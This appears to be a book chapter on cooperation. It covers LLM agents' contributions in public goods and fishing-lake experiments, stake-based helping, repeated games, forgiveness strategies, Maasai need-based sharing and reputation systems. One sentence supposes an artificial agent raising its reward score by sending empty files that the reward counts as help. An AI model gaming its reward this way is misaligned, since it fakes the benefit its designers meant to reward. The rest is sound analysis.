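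In a public goods game, a model that works out its own best choice will give nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* with groups of seven agents, with every agent in a group running the same model. The agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, they chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target 1.

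| Model | Average gift (of 20) | Gifts of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They gave less than the other four, but the paper's title is too sweeping, because o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode by this measure and kept giving around half its tokens. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort also each come from a single run.

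A large gift may also reflect a misunderstanding of the game rather than good will. Llama 3.3 70B explained one gift of 20 tokens partly by writing that larger contributions would raise its own payoff. In any group with at least two members, a token given returns 0.8 or less to the giver, so this was a mistake unless rewards for the gift made up the loss. o1-mini correctly wrote that it would earn more by giving nothing when nobody could punish it. Some of the apparent decline in cooperation may therefore come from models that understand the game better.

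To enforce cooperation, all the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o did not punish at all. People did the opposite in the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, punishing 1.66 times for every reward. A reward takes as much from the giver as it adds to the receiver, so two agents that reward each other gain nothing overall.

By 2026, the gap in cooperation between models with and without reasoning had narrowed. In Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval experiments, newer models refused to cooperate without added encouragement, whether or not they used reasoning. Of the six models tested, only GPT-4o ever cooperated without such encouragement.

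### Small groups and large ones

Willis and colleagues tested newer models in much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in words and then turn each one into a program. For half of the strategies, they told the models to put the group first, and for the other half, to put the agent itself first. The programs could then play without further calls to the models, and each received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

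The same instructions produced different behavior from different models. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, but when most of a group used GPT's selfish strategies, almost nobody contributed anything.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of another user who had earned more. The table shows the users' total payoff after many rounds of copying, scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 (the highest).

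| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Half the group must give | 57 | 23 |
| Common-pool resource | 91 | 15 |

Copying high earners can favour cooperation in small groups because chance sometimes puts cooperative agents together. If half the population is cooperative, about one in 16 random groups of four consists only of cooperative agents. Members of such a group earn a lot, so others copy them. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion, so nearly every cooperative agent shares its group with selfish agents that earn more.

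The giver's loss grew along with group size between the two columns. The multiplier in the public goods game stayed at 2, so a gift that left its giver half a unit worse off in the small groups left its giver 31/32 of a unit worse off in the large ones. Cooperation might hold up better in a project that becomes more productive as more people join. But many real goods resemble the game. For instance, when thousands of programs share one online service, a program that limits its own use barely shortens its own wait.

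### Voting on a harvest limit

The agents in Willis and colleagues' simulations could not talk or make rules. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, which Gupta, Zhong and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, describes a simulated lake where agents could do more. They chose how hard to fish, could punish others at a loss to themselves, saw how well some others were doing, and voted on a shared fishing rule. They were not told how their actions led to payoffs and had to learn this from experience.

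The lake's fish stock could regrow slowly or quickly. A lake with a capacity of 100 tons would gain at most 5 tons per round in the slow version and 15 in the fast one. Agents also had to eat, and a run ended when the first agent starved or the fish ran out, so an agent could fail by taking too little as well as too much.

Gupta and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout 17B and Qwen3-32B in runs of up to 50 rounds. Some agents began with an altruistic principle, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one. In the slow lake, the larger models tended to last longer when they began as altruists, while the smaller ones collapsed early either way. In the fast lake, several smaller models did better when they began as selfish, because the altruists sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1,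 a reasoning model, lasted significantly longer there than every other model. Reasoning can help a group manage a lake even if it encourages free-riding in a public goods game, because selfish and generous agents both benefit from working out how the fish regrow.

To see what kept the groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed voting, information about how others were doing, or both, in tests with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only the vote. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds with both. The information may have hurt groups that could vote because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the fish run out.

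The vote alone worked best for groups that began selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds. It worked much better for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which averaged 32.3 rounds, than for GPT-4o, which averaged 16.7. These results fit Ostrom's observation that users do better when they help make the rules, although she studied people who had far more at stake and much longer to learn.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through some runs, the fish ran out sooner, but the agents in those runs were simple programs with fixed rules for punishing. The researchers did not repeat the test with language models, which could punish in every version of the lake. It is therefore unclear whether the vote would have worked as well if nobody could have enforced the result.

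## Having a stake in a partner's success

Votes and fines change what an agent gains by cooperating, but an agent may not need them if it already gains whenever its partner does. Suppose firm A owns 40 percent of firm B. In the favour game, A loses 1 by helping and raises B's profits by 3. A's share of that increase is 1.2, so A ends up 0.2 better off, even if B never returns the favour or finds out about it.

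A's *stake* in B, or *s*, is the share of B's gain or loss that counts as A's own. By helping, A loses *c* and gets back *s* times *b*. Helping therefore pays when

*sb* > *c*, or equivalently *s* > *c*/*b*

In the favour game, *c*/*b* is 1/3. The table shows the game when each agent has a stake of 1/2 in the other. Each payoff is the agent's original payoff plus half of the other's.

| | B helps | B does not help |
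|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A does not help** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Helping is now the best response for both A and B, whatever the other does. Mutual help is therefore the only equilibrium, and nobody has to enforce it.

If A has a stake of 1/2 and B has none, A still helps and B still refuses. Before counting A's stake, A loses 1 and B gains 3. This outcome was unstable in the original game, but A now has no reason to withdraw. A stake can therefore sustain both one-sided help and exchange.

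The biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed this condition in *Cooperation through Interdependence* (2005). Wu, Számadó and colleagues explain in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (2021) that *sb* is a secondary benefit the helper receives because the recipient gained. The stake is negative if B's gains hurt A, as they might if the two compete. Aktipis points out in *Principles of cooperation across systems* (2015) that even a small stake can justify helping someone in great need. With a stake of 1/10, A should help whenever the favour is worth more to B than ten times what A gives up.

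### Relatives, partners and shade trees

Biologists already had a rule of this form for relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *b* and *c* are effects on reproduction and *r* is relatedness. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* defines relatedness as the chance that two individuals share a gene variant, beyond the chance for any two members of the population. It is normally 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. With the favour game's numbers, selection would favour helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on evolving robots. The rule's predictions were accurate even though the robots' genes interacted in ways that its usual derivation excludes.

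Roberts replaced relatedness (*r*) with stake (*s*), which makes kinship one of several sources of a stake. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, list other people one can have a stake in, including long-term mates, in-laws, and members of a group that is safer when it is larger. Stakes can be unequal and can change, whereas relatedness between siblings is the same in both directions and fixed for life. A person who is about to leave a group has less reason to care how its members do, and a hunter who becomes more skilled gives others a larger stake in her health.

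A stake in a partner also differs from kinship. A brother has an evolutionary interest in his sister's reproduction because her children carry some of his genes, while an unrelated partner matters only for what the partner will do. Barclay (2025) supports this distinction in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* with experiments he ran with Pleasant. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and could sometimes help their partner anonymously between rounds. They were more willing to help a cooperative partner if this kept the partner in the game than if it only raised the partner's earnings. They made no such distinction for partners who had refused to cooperate.

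Helping a partner because of a stake in its success also differs from helping in the hope of repayment. Barclay gives the example of animals that benefit from keeping alive a tree that shades them. The tree cannot notice their help or decide to return it, but it keeps growing leaves because it benefits from them itself. The animals don't have to rely on a promise, just as John could count on Carol to restart the e-mail server as long as she needed it herself.

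### Measuring a shared fate

In *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018) use a broader term, *fitness interdependence*, for how much organisms affect one another's success in passing on their genes. It describes the relationship between organisms, whereas a stake belongs to one of them. Aktipis and colleagues compare it to a Ferris wheel. Passengers in the same car rise and fall together, passengers in opposite cars move in opposite directions, and passengers on different wheels have no connection.

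The picture leaves out the part of their definition that requires A to gain because B does. Passengers in the same car rise together, but neither lifts the other. Likewise, two farms in one valley may have good harvests in the same years because the same rain falls on both, yet one farmer gains nothing by mending the other's fence. A correlation between two agents' fortunes is therefore not enough to make helping worthwhile.

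One of their examples does have this causal link. Maasai herders form partnerships called *osotua*, in which each must give livestock when the other is in need, without expecting repayment. If a herder's partner loses his animals, the herder loses someone who could have helped him in a later drought. But osotua partners are also obliged to help, so their gifts do not show how much they would give if they had only a stake in each other's success.

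Researchers can rarely measure how one person's help affects another's lifetime reproduction. Aktipis and colleagues suggest using computer models and a questionnaire that asks people how closely their fate is tied to someone else's. The answers measure a belief, which may be wrong. Aktipis and colleagues warn that people can create a false impression of shared fate by calling strangers "brother" or putting them through extreme rituals, and that this may even lead people to sacrifice their lives. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* links the belief to behaviour, but cooperating might also make people feel a shared fate.

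An agent may want to prove that it has a stake in a partner's success. Among Martu Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, the better ones give away a larger proportion of their catch. Barclay and colleagues propose that this generosity shows how much a hunter values the others, who then trust her to look after their children or share firewood.

Their model has two steps, illustrated here with the favour game's payoffs. First, A may give B a gift that takes 4 from A and is worth 3 to B. B then decides whether to trust A. If B does, A can repay the trust, leaving each with 2, or betray it, taking 3 and leaving B with −1.

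The gift takes 4 from A. With no stake in B, A would betray B and gain only 3, so giving would not be worthwhile. With a stake of 1/2, A would repay B's trust, which is worth 3 to A (its own 2 plus half of B's 2), and would also get back 1.5 from the gift. This total of 4.5 is more than the gift took, so giving is worthwhile. B can therefore infer that an agent that makes this gift has a stake. B could not infer this from a gift that took only 2 from A, because even an agent planning betrayal would make it.

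### The payoffs people act on

In *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut studied how people respond to situations like these. They first separated the sources of each person's payoff. In the favour game, A loses 1 if A helps and gains 3 if B helps, so B's choice affects A's payoff more than A's own choice does. A's payoff is the sum of the two effects. In Ana and Davi's joint paper, Ana benefits from her work only if Davi also does his, so her payoff also depends on the combination of their choices.

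*Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies* (Syme and Balliet, 2024) describes four ways in which situations differ: how far people's interests agree, how much their outcomes depend on each other, whether one person depends more than the other, and whether each person's best action depends on what the other does. The paper cites decades of experiments in which people cooperated more when their interests agreed more closely.

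Kelley and Thibaut then distinguished the payoffs people are given from the payoffs they act on. They called the change from one to the other a *transformation of motivation*. The table shows how A would value each outcome of the favour game under different aims.

| A's aim | Both help | Only A helps | Only B helps | Neither helps | Does A help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | No |
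| Combined payoff | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Lead over B | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Equality | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | If B does |

Someone who wants the highest combined payoff acts as if *s* were 1, and someone who wants to stay ahead acts as if it were −1. No fixed value of *s* describes someone who wants equality, because whether they want B to gain depends on who is ahead.

Caring about a partner's success can change how an agent behaves without changing what anyone receives from a given action. If helping B costs A 1 unit of money, A gets none of it back by merely caring about B, whereas owning 40 percent of B would give A part of B's profits.

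People differ fairly consistently in such aims. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* defines a person's *social value orientation* as their preference for how outcomes are divided between themselves and others. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to divide money between themselves and a fictional stranger. According to *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas but have an inconsistent association*, half a century of research shows that these choices predict cooperation in the laboratory, and several field studies support this. The measure is better for predicting cooperation than for explaining it, since it uses people's choices about sharing to predict other choices about sharing.

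Experimenters can also give people an aim. In *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) used a game in which two players take turns either passing, which lets the total prize grow, or stopping and taking the larger share. Participants played 20 rounds for real money, with a new anonymous partner each time. Those given no particular aim played differently from those led to focus on their own gain. The printed payoffs alone would therefore have been a poor guide to what players wanted when no one had given them an aim.

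People have to recognise what kind of situation they are in before they respond to it. In *Adaptations to infer fitness interdependence promote the evolution of cooperation*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2023) simulated populations of 60 agents playing many different games with one another. Some agents always cooperated, some never did, and others gave up a little of their payoff to learn whether the players' interests agreed, then cooperated if they did. When the games varied widely, selection favoured this third type in about 65 percent of the environments tested. These agents often raised cooperation even where the average game was a prisoner's dilemma. When the games were much alike, the information was worth getting only if agents gave up almost nothing for it.

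### Many partners and replaceable ones

An agent's stake in a partner's success can shrink as more agents share the gains, just as the return on a contribution can in the public goods game. Suppose *n* firms pool their revenue and divide it equally, but each pays its own expenses. If firm A spends 1 to raise firm B's revenue by 3, A gets back 3/*n*, so A profits from helping if there are two firms but not if there are four.

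If the firms also pool their expenses, A pays only 1/*n* of the cost and gains 2/*n* overall. A then profits from helping in a group of any size, but with 100 firms it gains only 0.02, and any small inconvenience that A bears alone would outweigh that.

When several agents have a stake in the same partner, each would rather another agent spent the resources to save it, just as group members would rather someone else punished a free-rider, and the partner may fail while they wait.

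Barclay's model shows how much a stake depends on whether the partner is replaceable. Two agents exchange favours repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *w* that the partner remains available. The exchange lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average and is worth *b* − *c* per round. Now suppose A can pay *a* to raise its partner's chance of surviving this round by Δ*w*. If the partner is lost anyway, A finds an equally good one with probability *f*. Secret help pays when

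(1 − *f*) × Δ*w*/(1 − *w*) × (*b* − *c*) > *a*

In the favour game with *w* = 0.9, the exchange lasts ten rounds on average and is worth 20 to A. If A can raise the partner's chance of surviving from 0.9 to 1, it should give up as much as 2 to do so when no replacement exists, as much as 1 when it has an even chance of finding one, and nothing when it is sure to find one. The experiments with Pleasant fit this pattern. People were less willing to save a partner when a good alternative was available, but a bad alternative did not have this effect.

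In this model, the partner does not have to repay the rescue, but it must keep exchanging favours afterwards. This kind of stake therefore gives A a reason to protect an exchange that already works, but it cannot explain how the exchange began.

### Partners who threaten to fail

B can take advantage of A's stake. Suppose B's failure would cost A 20, and B can spend 1 on a backup system that prevents breakdowns. Without the backup, B has a 50 percent chance of a breakdown that will ruin it unless someone pays 5 for repairs. If B had to pay for its own repairs, it would buy the backup, since repairs would otherwise cost it 2.5 on average. If B expects A to pay for repairs to avoid losing 20, B saves 1 by going without the backup, and A faces an average bill of 2.5.

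If A announces beforehand that it will not pay, B has little reason to believe it, because once the breakdown happens, A loses 20 by refusing and only 5 by paying. Economists call B's carelessness *moral hazard*. A large stake makes the problem worse, because A has more to lose by letting B fail.

B might also have the money for repairs and demand that A pay anyway. If B's failure would hurt B as much as A, B's threat to fail is a bluff, and A can safely refuse. The threat is more convincing if B can hide its savings or has a better option than continuing the exchange. Syme and Balliet note that people who know others depend on them can use this as leverage.

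A can protect itself by keeping a second supplier of weather records. Having a replacement makes A less willing to rescue B, which gives B less opportunity to exploit A.

### Stakes in the world and stakes in a reward

Programmers can give an artificial agent a stake in another agent's success by adding part of the other's payoff to its reward. One version of Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade the pieces they need, similarly uses a shared score. The designer can choose any value of *s* and can give an agent a stake in others that have nothing to offer in return. A program in Bruno's place could have a reason to typeset Ana's paper even if she could do nothing for the program, and its stake would not shrink when another author came along.

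A designer can also produce cooperation without giving agents a stake in each other's success. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* describes artificial agents that prefer payoffs close to some target. Each agent values a payoff *V* at *T* − |*I* − *V*|, where *T* is the highest payoff in the game and *I* is the agent's target. If the target is close enough to the highest payoff, a prisoner's dilemma remains one. But an agent in the favour game with a target of 2 values mutual help at 3 and taking without giving at 2. It therefore helps a partner it expects to help, although its reward does not depend on the partner's welfare.

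Each kind of stake can fail in its own way. A firm that needs B's weather records has a reason to keep B in business even when nobody is watching, and any other self-interested firm with the same need would have the same reason. But the firm must know that it needs B, and its reason disappears if it finds another supplier. It also needs B only to keep producing records, and might even prefer B to remain too poor to buy its own computers.

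A stake written into a reward survives changes in how useful B is, but it depends on how the designer measures B's gain. If the reward counts the files B receives, an agent can raise its score by sending empty ones. The agent's owner can also rewrite the reward. Suppose two owners care only about the original payoffs, and each chooses to give their agent a stake of 1/2 or none. If both include the stake, their agents help each other and each owner gets 2. An owner who secretly removes it gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. The owners therefore face the same favour game as their agents, and each does best by removing the stake.

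## Repeated exchange and reputation

An owner who secretly removes the stake gains only until the other owner notices and does the same. Agents that expect to meet again are in a similar position. Refusing to help in the one-off favour game saves 1 and has no later consequences, but in a repeated game it may lose the agent its partner's future help.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ (delta) that A and B will play another. Each helps until the other refuses and then never helps again, a strategy that game theorists call *grim trigger*. After any round, the agents can expect an average of δ/(1 − δ) more. If A refuses, it saves *c* now and gives up a net gain of *b* − *c* in each of those later rounds. Helping therefore pays when

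(*b* − *c*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *c*, or equivalently δ ≥ *c*/*b*

In the favour game, cooperation lasts only if δ is at least 1/3. If δ is 1/2, A expects one more round, worth 2, so A would lose more by refusing than the 1 it would save. If δ is 1/4, A expects only a third of a round, worth 2/3, so A refuses.

B's threat to stop helping is believable. Once A has refused and is going to keep refusing, B does best by refusing too.

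The ratio *c*/*b* was also the smallest stake at which helping is worthwhile. A helper with a stake in the partner gets back part of the partner's gain, while repetition gives the helper a probability δ of receiving a whole favour in return.

### When one partner needs the exchange less

Suppose firm B has almost finished building its own computer cluster, so A's help is now worth only 1.25 to B, while B still gives up 1 to help A. B gains 0.25 per round, so it helps only if δ is at least 1/1.25, or 0.8. A still needs a δ of only 1/3, but the exchange lasts only if both agents have a reason to continue.

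| Value of A's help to B | Lowest δ at which B helps | Average number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 or less | None | – |

The agent that depends less on the other therefore decides whether the exchange continues. If δ is 0.7, A would continue, but B refuses, and A expects this and refuses too. If B gains less from A's help than it gives up, B loses in every round, and a longer future adds to the loss.

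A can make the exchange worthwhile for B by giving more. If A does two favours for each one it receives, B gets 2.5 for giving up 1 and needs a δ of at least 0.4. A now gets 3 for giving up 2, so it needs a δ of at least 2/3. Both conditions hold when δ is 0.7, so the exchange can go ahead, but on worse terms for A.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, assume that the more an agent depends on a partner, the more strongly it responds to what that partner does. That is a modelling choice, and the payoffs here give A a reason to do the opposite. If A ended the original one-for-one exchange over a single refusal, A would lose 2 per round and B only 0.25, so A may prefer to overlook the refusal.

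### Many possible bargains

Lopsided bargains can last even when both agents value help equally. In the original favour game, suppose A helps in every round and B only in every second round. A's payoff averages 0.5 per round and B's 2.5. If B will stop helping altogether as soon as A refuses, A does better by continuing to help than by refusing, provided δ is above about 0.77.

This is an example of the *folk theorem*, named that because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. Roughly, if δ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the favour game, an agent can guarantee itself 0 by never helping. The threat of ending the exchange can therefore keep an agent cooperating in any bargain worth more than 0 to it, even an unfair or inefficient one.

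Permanent refusal is also an equilibrium, because an agent that helps a partner that will always refuse loses 1 each time and gets nothing back. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that the folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict that it will happen.

Experiments give a better idea of when it does. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. In most of the experiments, people played many repeated games, each with a new partner. The table shows the estimated share of people who would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs in the same proportions as the favour game's.

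| Experience | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly responded to δ, but experienced players did. At δ = 0.105, where mutual help is not an equilibrium, experienced players mostly stopped helping. Dal Bó and Fréchette had found the same decline in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. At δ = 0.5, only half of the experienced players tried mutual help, even though it is an equilibrium.

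Uncertainty about the partner may explain this. Suppose A thinks that B plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise never helps. Helping in the opening round lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B does, and raises it by 2 in each later round if B plays grim trigger. Helping is the better choice if *p* is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This means *p* must be at least 50 percent when δ is 0.5, but 6 percent is enough when δ is 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise conclude that most people cooperate only when it is a good choice even under considerable doubt about the partner.

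Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the partner's strategy by pairing people with robots that they knew would play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player refuses once and then never cooperating again. Even then, some people cooperated for a while and then refused, perhaps hoping to do so just before the game ended. Others started cooperating again after refusing, although the robot would never help them again.

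### A known last round

If A and B know which round is the last, neither loses any later help by refusing in that round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to round 1, as it does for punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. A self-interested agent therefore has no reason to help in a game known to last four rounds. A game with a δ of 0.75 also lasts four rounds on average, but mutual help is an equilibrium because nobody knows which round will be the last.

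In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with a known end and games with an uncertain one, and found that an uncertain future significantly reduced opportunism. In games with a known end, people often cooperate early and stop near the finish, although reasoning backward from the last round would lead them to defect throughout.

Firms that trade favours may do better not to set an end date for the arrangement. But if one of them secretly knows that it will close next month, it can accept a last favour and return nothing.

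### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger is a poor strategy when agents make mistakes. If B's server fails while sending the weather records, A sees only that the records did not arrive and ends the exchange for good.

*Tit for tat* is less severe. It helps in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous one. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, but it handles mistakes badly too. If A refuses by accident, B refuses in the next round while A helps, then A refuses while B helps, and they keep alternating. Each agent's payoff switches between 3 and −1. Over a long game with occasional mistakes, two such agents average 1 per round, no more than if each had decided by tossing a coin.

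| Strategy | Rule | Two such agents after one mistake | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Copy the partner's last action | Take turns refusing | Cannot end a feud |
| Generous tit for tat | The same, but help after a refusal two times in three | Usually recover quickly | Often helps a constant refuser |
| Tit for two tats | Refuse only after two refusals in a row | Carry on helping | A partner can refuse every second round |
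| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat an action that earned 2 or 3, change one that earned 0 or −1 | Both refuse once, then both help | Helps a constant refuser every second round |

The generous strategy forgives a refusal with probability two-thirds because any more forgiveness would make refusing profitable. A refusal saves the refuser 1. If it lowers the chance of the partner's next favour from certainty to two-thirds, the refuser also loses, on average, a third of 3, which is 1. In general, the limit is 1 − *c*/*b* (here 1 − 1/3) when another round is almost certain, and lower when it is not.

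Fudenberg and colleagues tested how 384 people deal with mistakes. In their main games, the chance of another round, δ, was 7/8, and the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's. A favour gave the recipient 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what the helper gave up.

When a favour was worth 1.5 times what the giver gave up, mutual help would be an equilibrium without mistakes, since δ only has to be at least 2/3. With mistakes, constant refusal was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 percent of the time. At higher ratios, where cooperation could be an equilibrium despite mistakes, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time. Less frequent mistakes had little effect on cooperation. When a favour was worth four times what the giver gave up, people cooperated 78 percent of the time without mistakes,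 82 percent with mistakes in one of 16 choices, and 59 percent with mistakes in one of eight.

In the games with a cooperative equilibrium, players still helped in 63 to 77 percent of cases after a partner's first refusal, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without mistakes. Few players used tit for tat. Those using the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three refusals before responding. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in these games, yet many players seem to have refused to help throughout.

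An agent has less need to forgive blindly if it can tell accidents from refusals. When Rand and Fudenberg let players see what their partners had intended, cooperation returned to about the level of games without mistakes. Firms could get some of this benefit by sharing logs that show whether a server failed or somebody cancelled the job.

### Needs that arise at random

In the repeated favour game, both agents need help in every round. If instead only one of them, chosen at random, needs help in each round, the other gives up 1 by helping now and can expect a net gain of 1 per later round instead of 2, so δ must be at least 1/2.

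Agents also have to decide what to do when one of them needs a second favour before the other has needed any. A strict debt-keeper refuses until the first favour is repaid. If both agents follow this rule, one of them is in debt two-thirds of the time, and half of the requests made during a debt come from the debtor. They therefore refuse a third of all requests, even though neither has tried to cheat. But neither can lose more than one favour to a partner that never repays.

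Maasai herders use both approaches. *Osotua* partners give when asked, while a herder who receives an *esile* ("debt") must later return an animal worth at least as much.

Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016) compared these rules in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* by extending a 2011 simulation of osotua. Two herders start with 70 animals each and need at least 64 to support their families. Herds grow by about 3.4 percent a year, but each has a one-in-ten chance every year of losing about 30 percent. A herder who stays below 64 for two years in a row drops out. An average loss would cut a herd of 70 to 49, and regrowing to 64 would normally take eight years, so a herder who suffers such a loss early on needs help.

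Under the need-based rule, herders ask only for what they lack, and partners give it if they can still keep 64 animals themselves. Under the debt rule, partners also refuse anyone who still owes them animals, and they limit how much they lend.

Pairs that gave according to need kept their herds longest, followed by pairs that tracked debts and then pairs that exchanged nothing. The table shows how closely the survival times of the two partners' herds were correlated and how unequal the partners' wealth was, from 0 (equal) to 1 (one herder owns everything).

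| Rule | Correlation of survival times | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Give according to need | 0.54 | 0.418 |
| Keep debts | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| No exchange | −0.01 | 0.576 |

Debt-keeping did worse partly because lenders can refuse animals to a herder who has had two bad years close together. A lender that refuses keeps its animals but may lose the partner it would have asked for help in its next drought.

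The advantage of need-based giving depends on several conditions. Neither rule reliably did better than no exchange unless herders granted at least 80 percent of the requests they could safely meet. If a drought hits both herds at once, neither partner has animals to spare. Debts also work well when needs are predictable. Aktipis and colleagues point out that if one person always needs help on Tuesdays and the other on Fridays, they can easily keep accounts.

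Aktipis and colleagues call the need-based rule "dominant", but they also compare the choice between the two rules to a stag hunt, which suggests a weaker claim. Two herders do best if both give according to need, but a herder whose partner keeps track of debts may have no reason to switch unless the partner does too.

*In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) extended the model to groups of up to 16 and added two kinds of cheating. "Stingy" herders refused to give animals they could spare, and "greedy" ones asked for animals they didn't need. Greed did little harm as long as herders in real need also asked, but only about a quarter of herders lasted 50 years in groups where stinginess was common.

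Lightner and colleagues conclude that herders benefit from giving, but all the herders in each simulated group followed the same rule. The results therefore compare generous groups with stingy ones and do not show what happens to one stingy herder among 15 generous ones. That herder could keep its own animals and still ask the others for theirs, much like a free-rider in a public goods game.

In one study, 218 Maasai in Tanzania imagined owning 20 cows and receiving a request from an osotua partner. On average, they said they would give 2.8 cows after a drought and 2.4 to help the partner marry a second wife. Only one person said they would give nothing, but the question was hypothetical, so no one had to give up a cow.

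Need-based giving is easier when partners can check each other's needs. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya, Aktipis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between the number of animals in a herder's herd and the number he owned. Firm A could hide its spare computing time much more easily than a herder could hide his animals.

### Reputation among strangers

A herder who gives up on an unpaid *esile* debt may from then on call the debtor *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven". *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* describes this as a mild rebuke. The name also serves as a warning to anyone who hears it, including people who have never lent the debtor anything.

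When agents decide whether to help a stranger by looking at how the stranger has treated others, biologists call it *indirect reciprocity*. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a condition for it to work. Suppose that agents help everyone except those they know to be refusers, and that each knows a stranger's record with probability *q*. An agent that helps gets *b* and gives up *c*. A constant refuser gives up nothing, but gets *b* only from agents that don't know its record. Helping does better when

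*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or equivalently *q* > *c*/*b*

In the favour game, helpers do better than refusers only if agents know a stranger's record more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, a helper averages 2 and a refuser 1.5. If they know it a fifth of the time, the helper still averages 2, but the refuser averages 2.4.

This kind of reciprocity can bring help to agents that have nothing to offer the helper. Ana has nothing Bruno needs, so whatever the value of δ, he would not typeset her paper in return for her help. But if Clara reviews papers only for colleagues who help others, he may do it to keep Clara's goodwill.

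The condition assumes that almost everyone else already helps. An agent that starts helping in a population of refusers gets nothing back. The condition also assumes that records distinguish refusing a cheat from refusing an honest agent. If records count only refusals, an agent damages its reputation by refusing a cheat, so it has a reason to keep helping cheats.

### False records and new names

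Records can also be wrong. Suppose a fraction *e* of the records that agents see are false, so that some helpers look like refusers and vice versa. A history of helping then raises an agent's chance of receiving help by *q*(1 − 2*e*) instead of *q*. If agents know a stranger's record half the time (*q* = 0.5) and one record in ten is false, the increase is 0.4, still above 1/3. If one in five is false, the increase falls to 0.3, and agents no longer gain by helping.

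Some agents have reasons to create false records. A competitor may report a refusal that never happened, and someone who owns several accounts can build a history of favours by trading between them. The linked accounts behind most of the x402 payments on Base could produce such a history automatically.

An agent that refuses to help may also drop its name and return as a newcomer. If everyone helps newcomers and a new name is free, a bad record has no effect, however widely the others share it. A registration fee can prevent this. In the favour game, changing names after every refusal saves an agent 1 per round, so a fee above 1 makes it not worthwhile.

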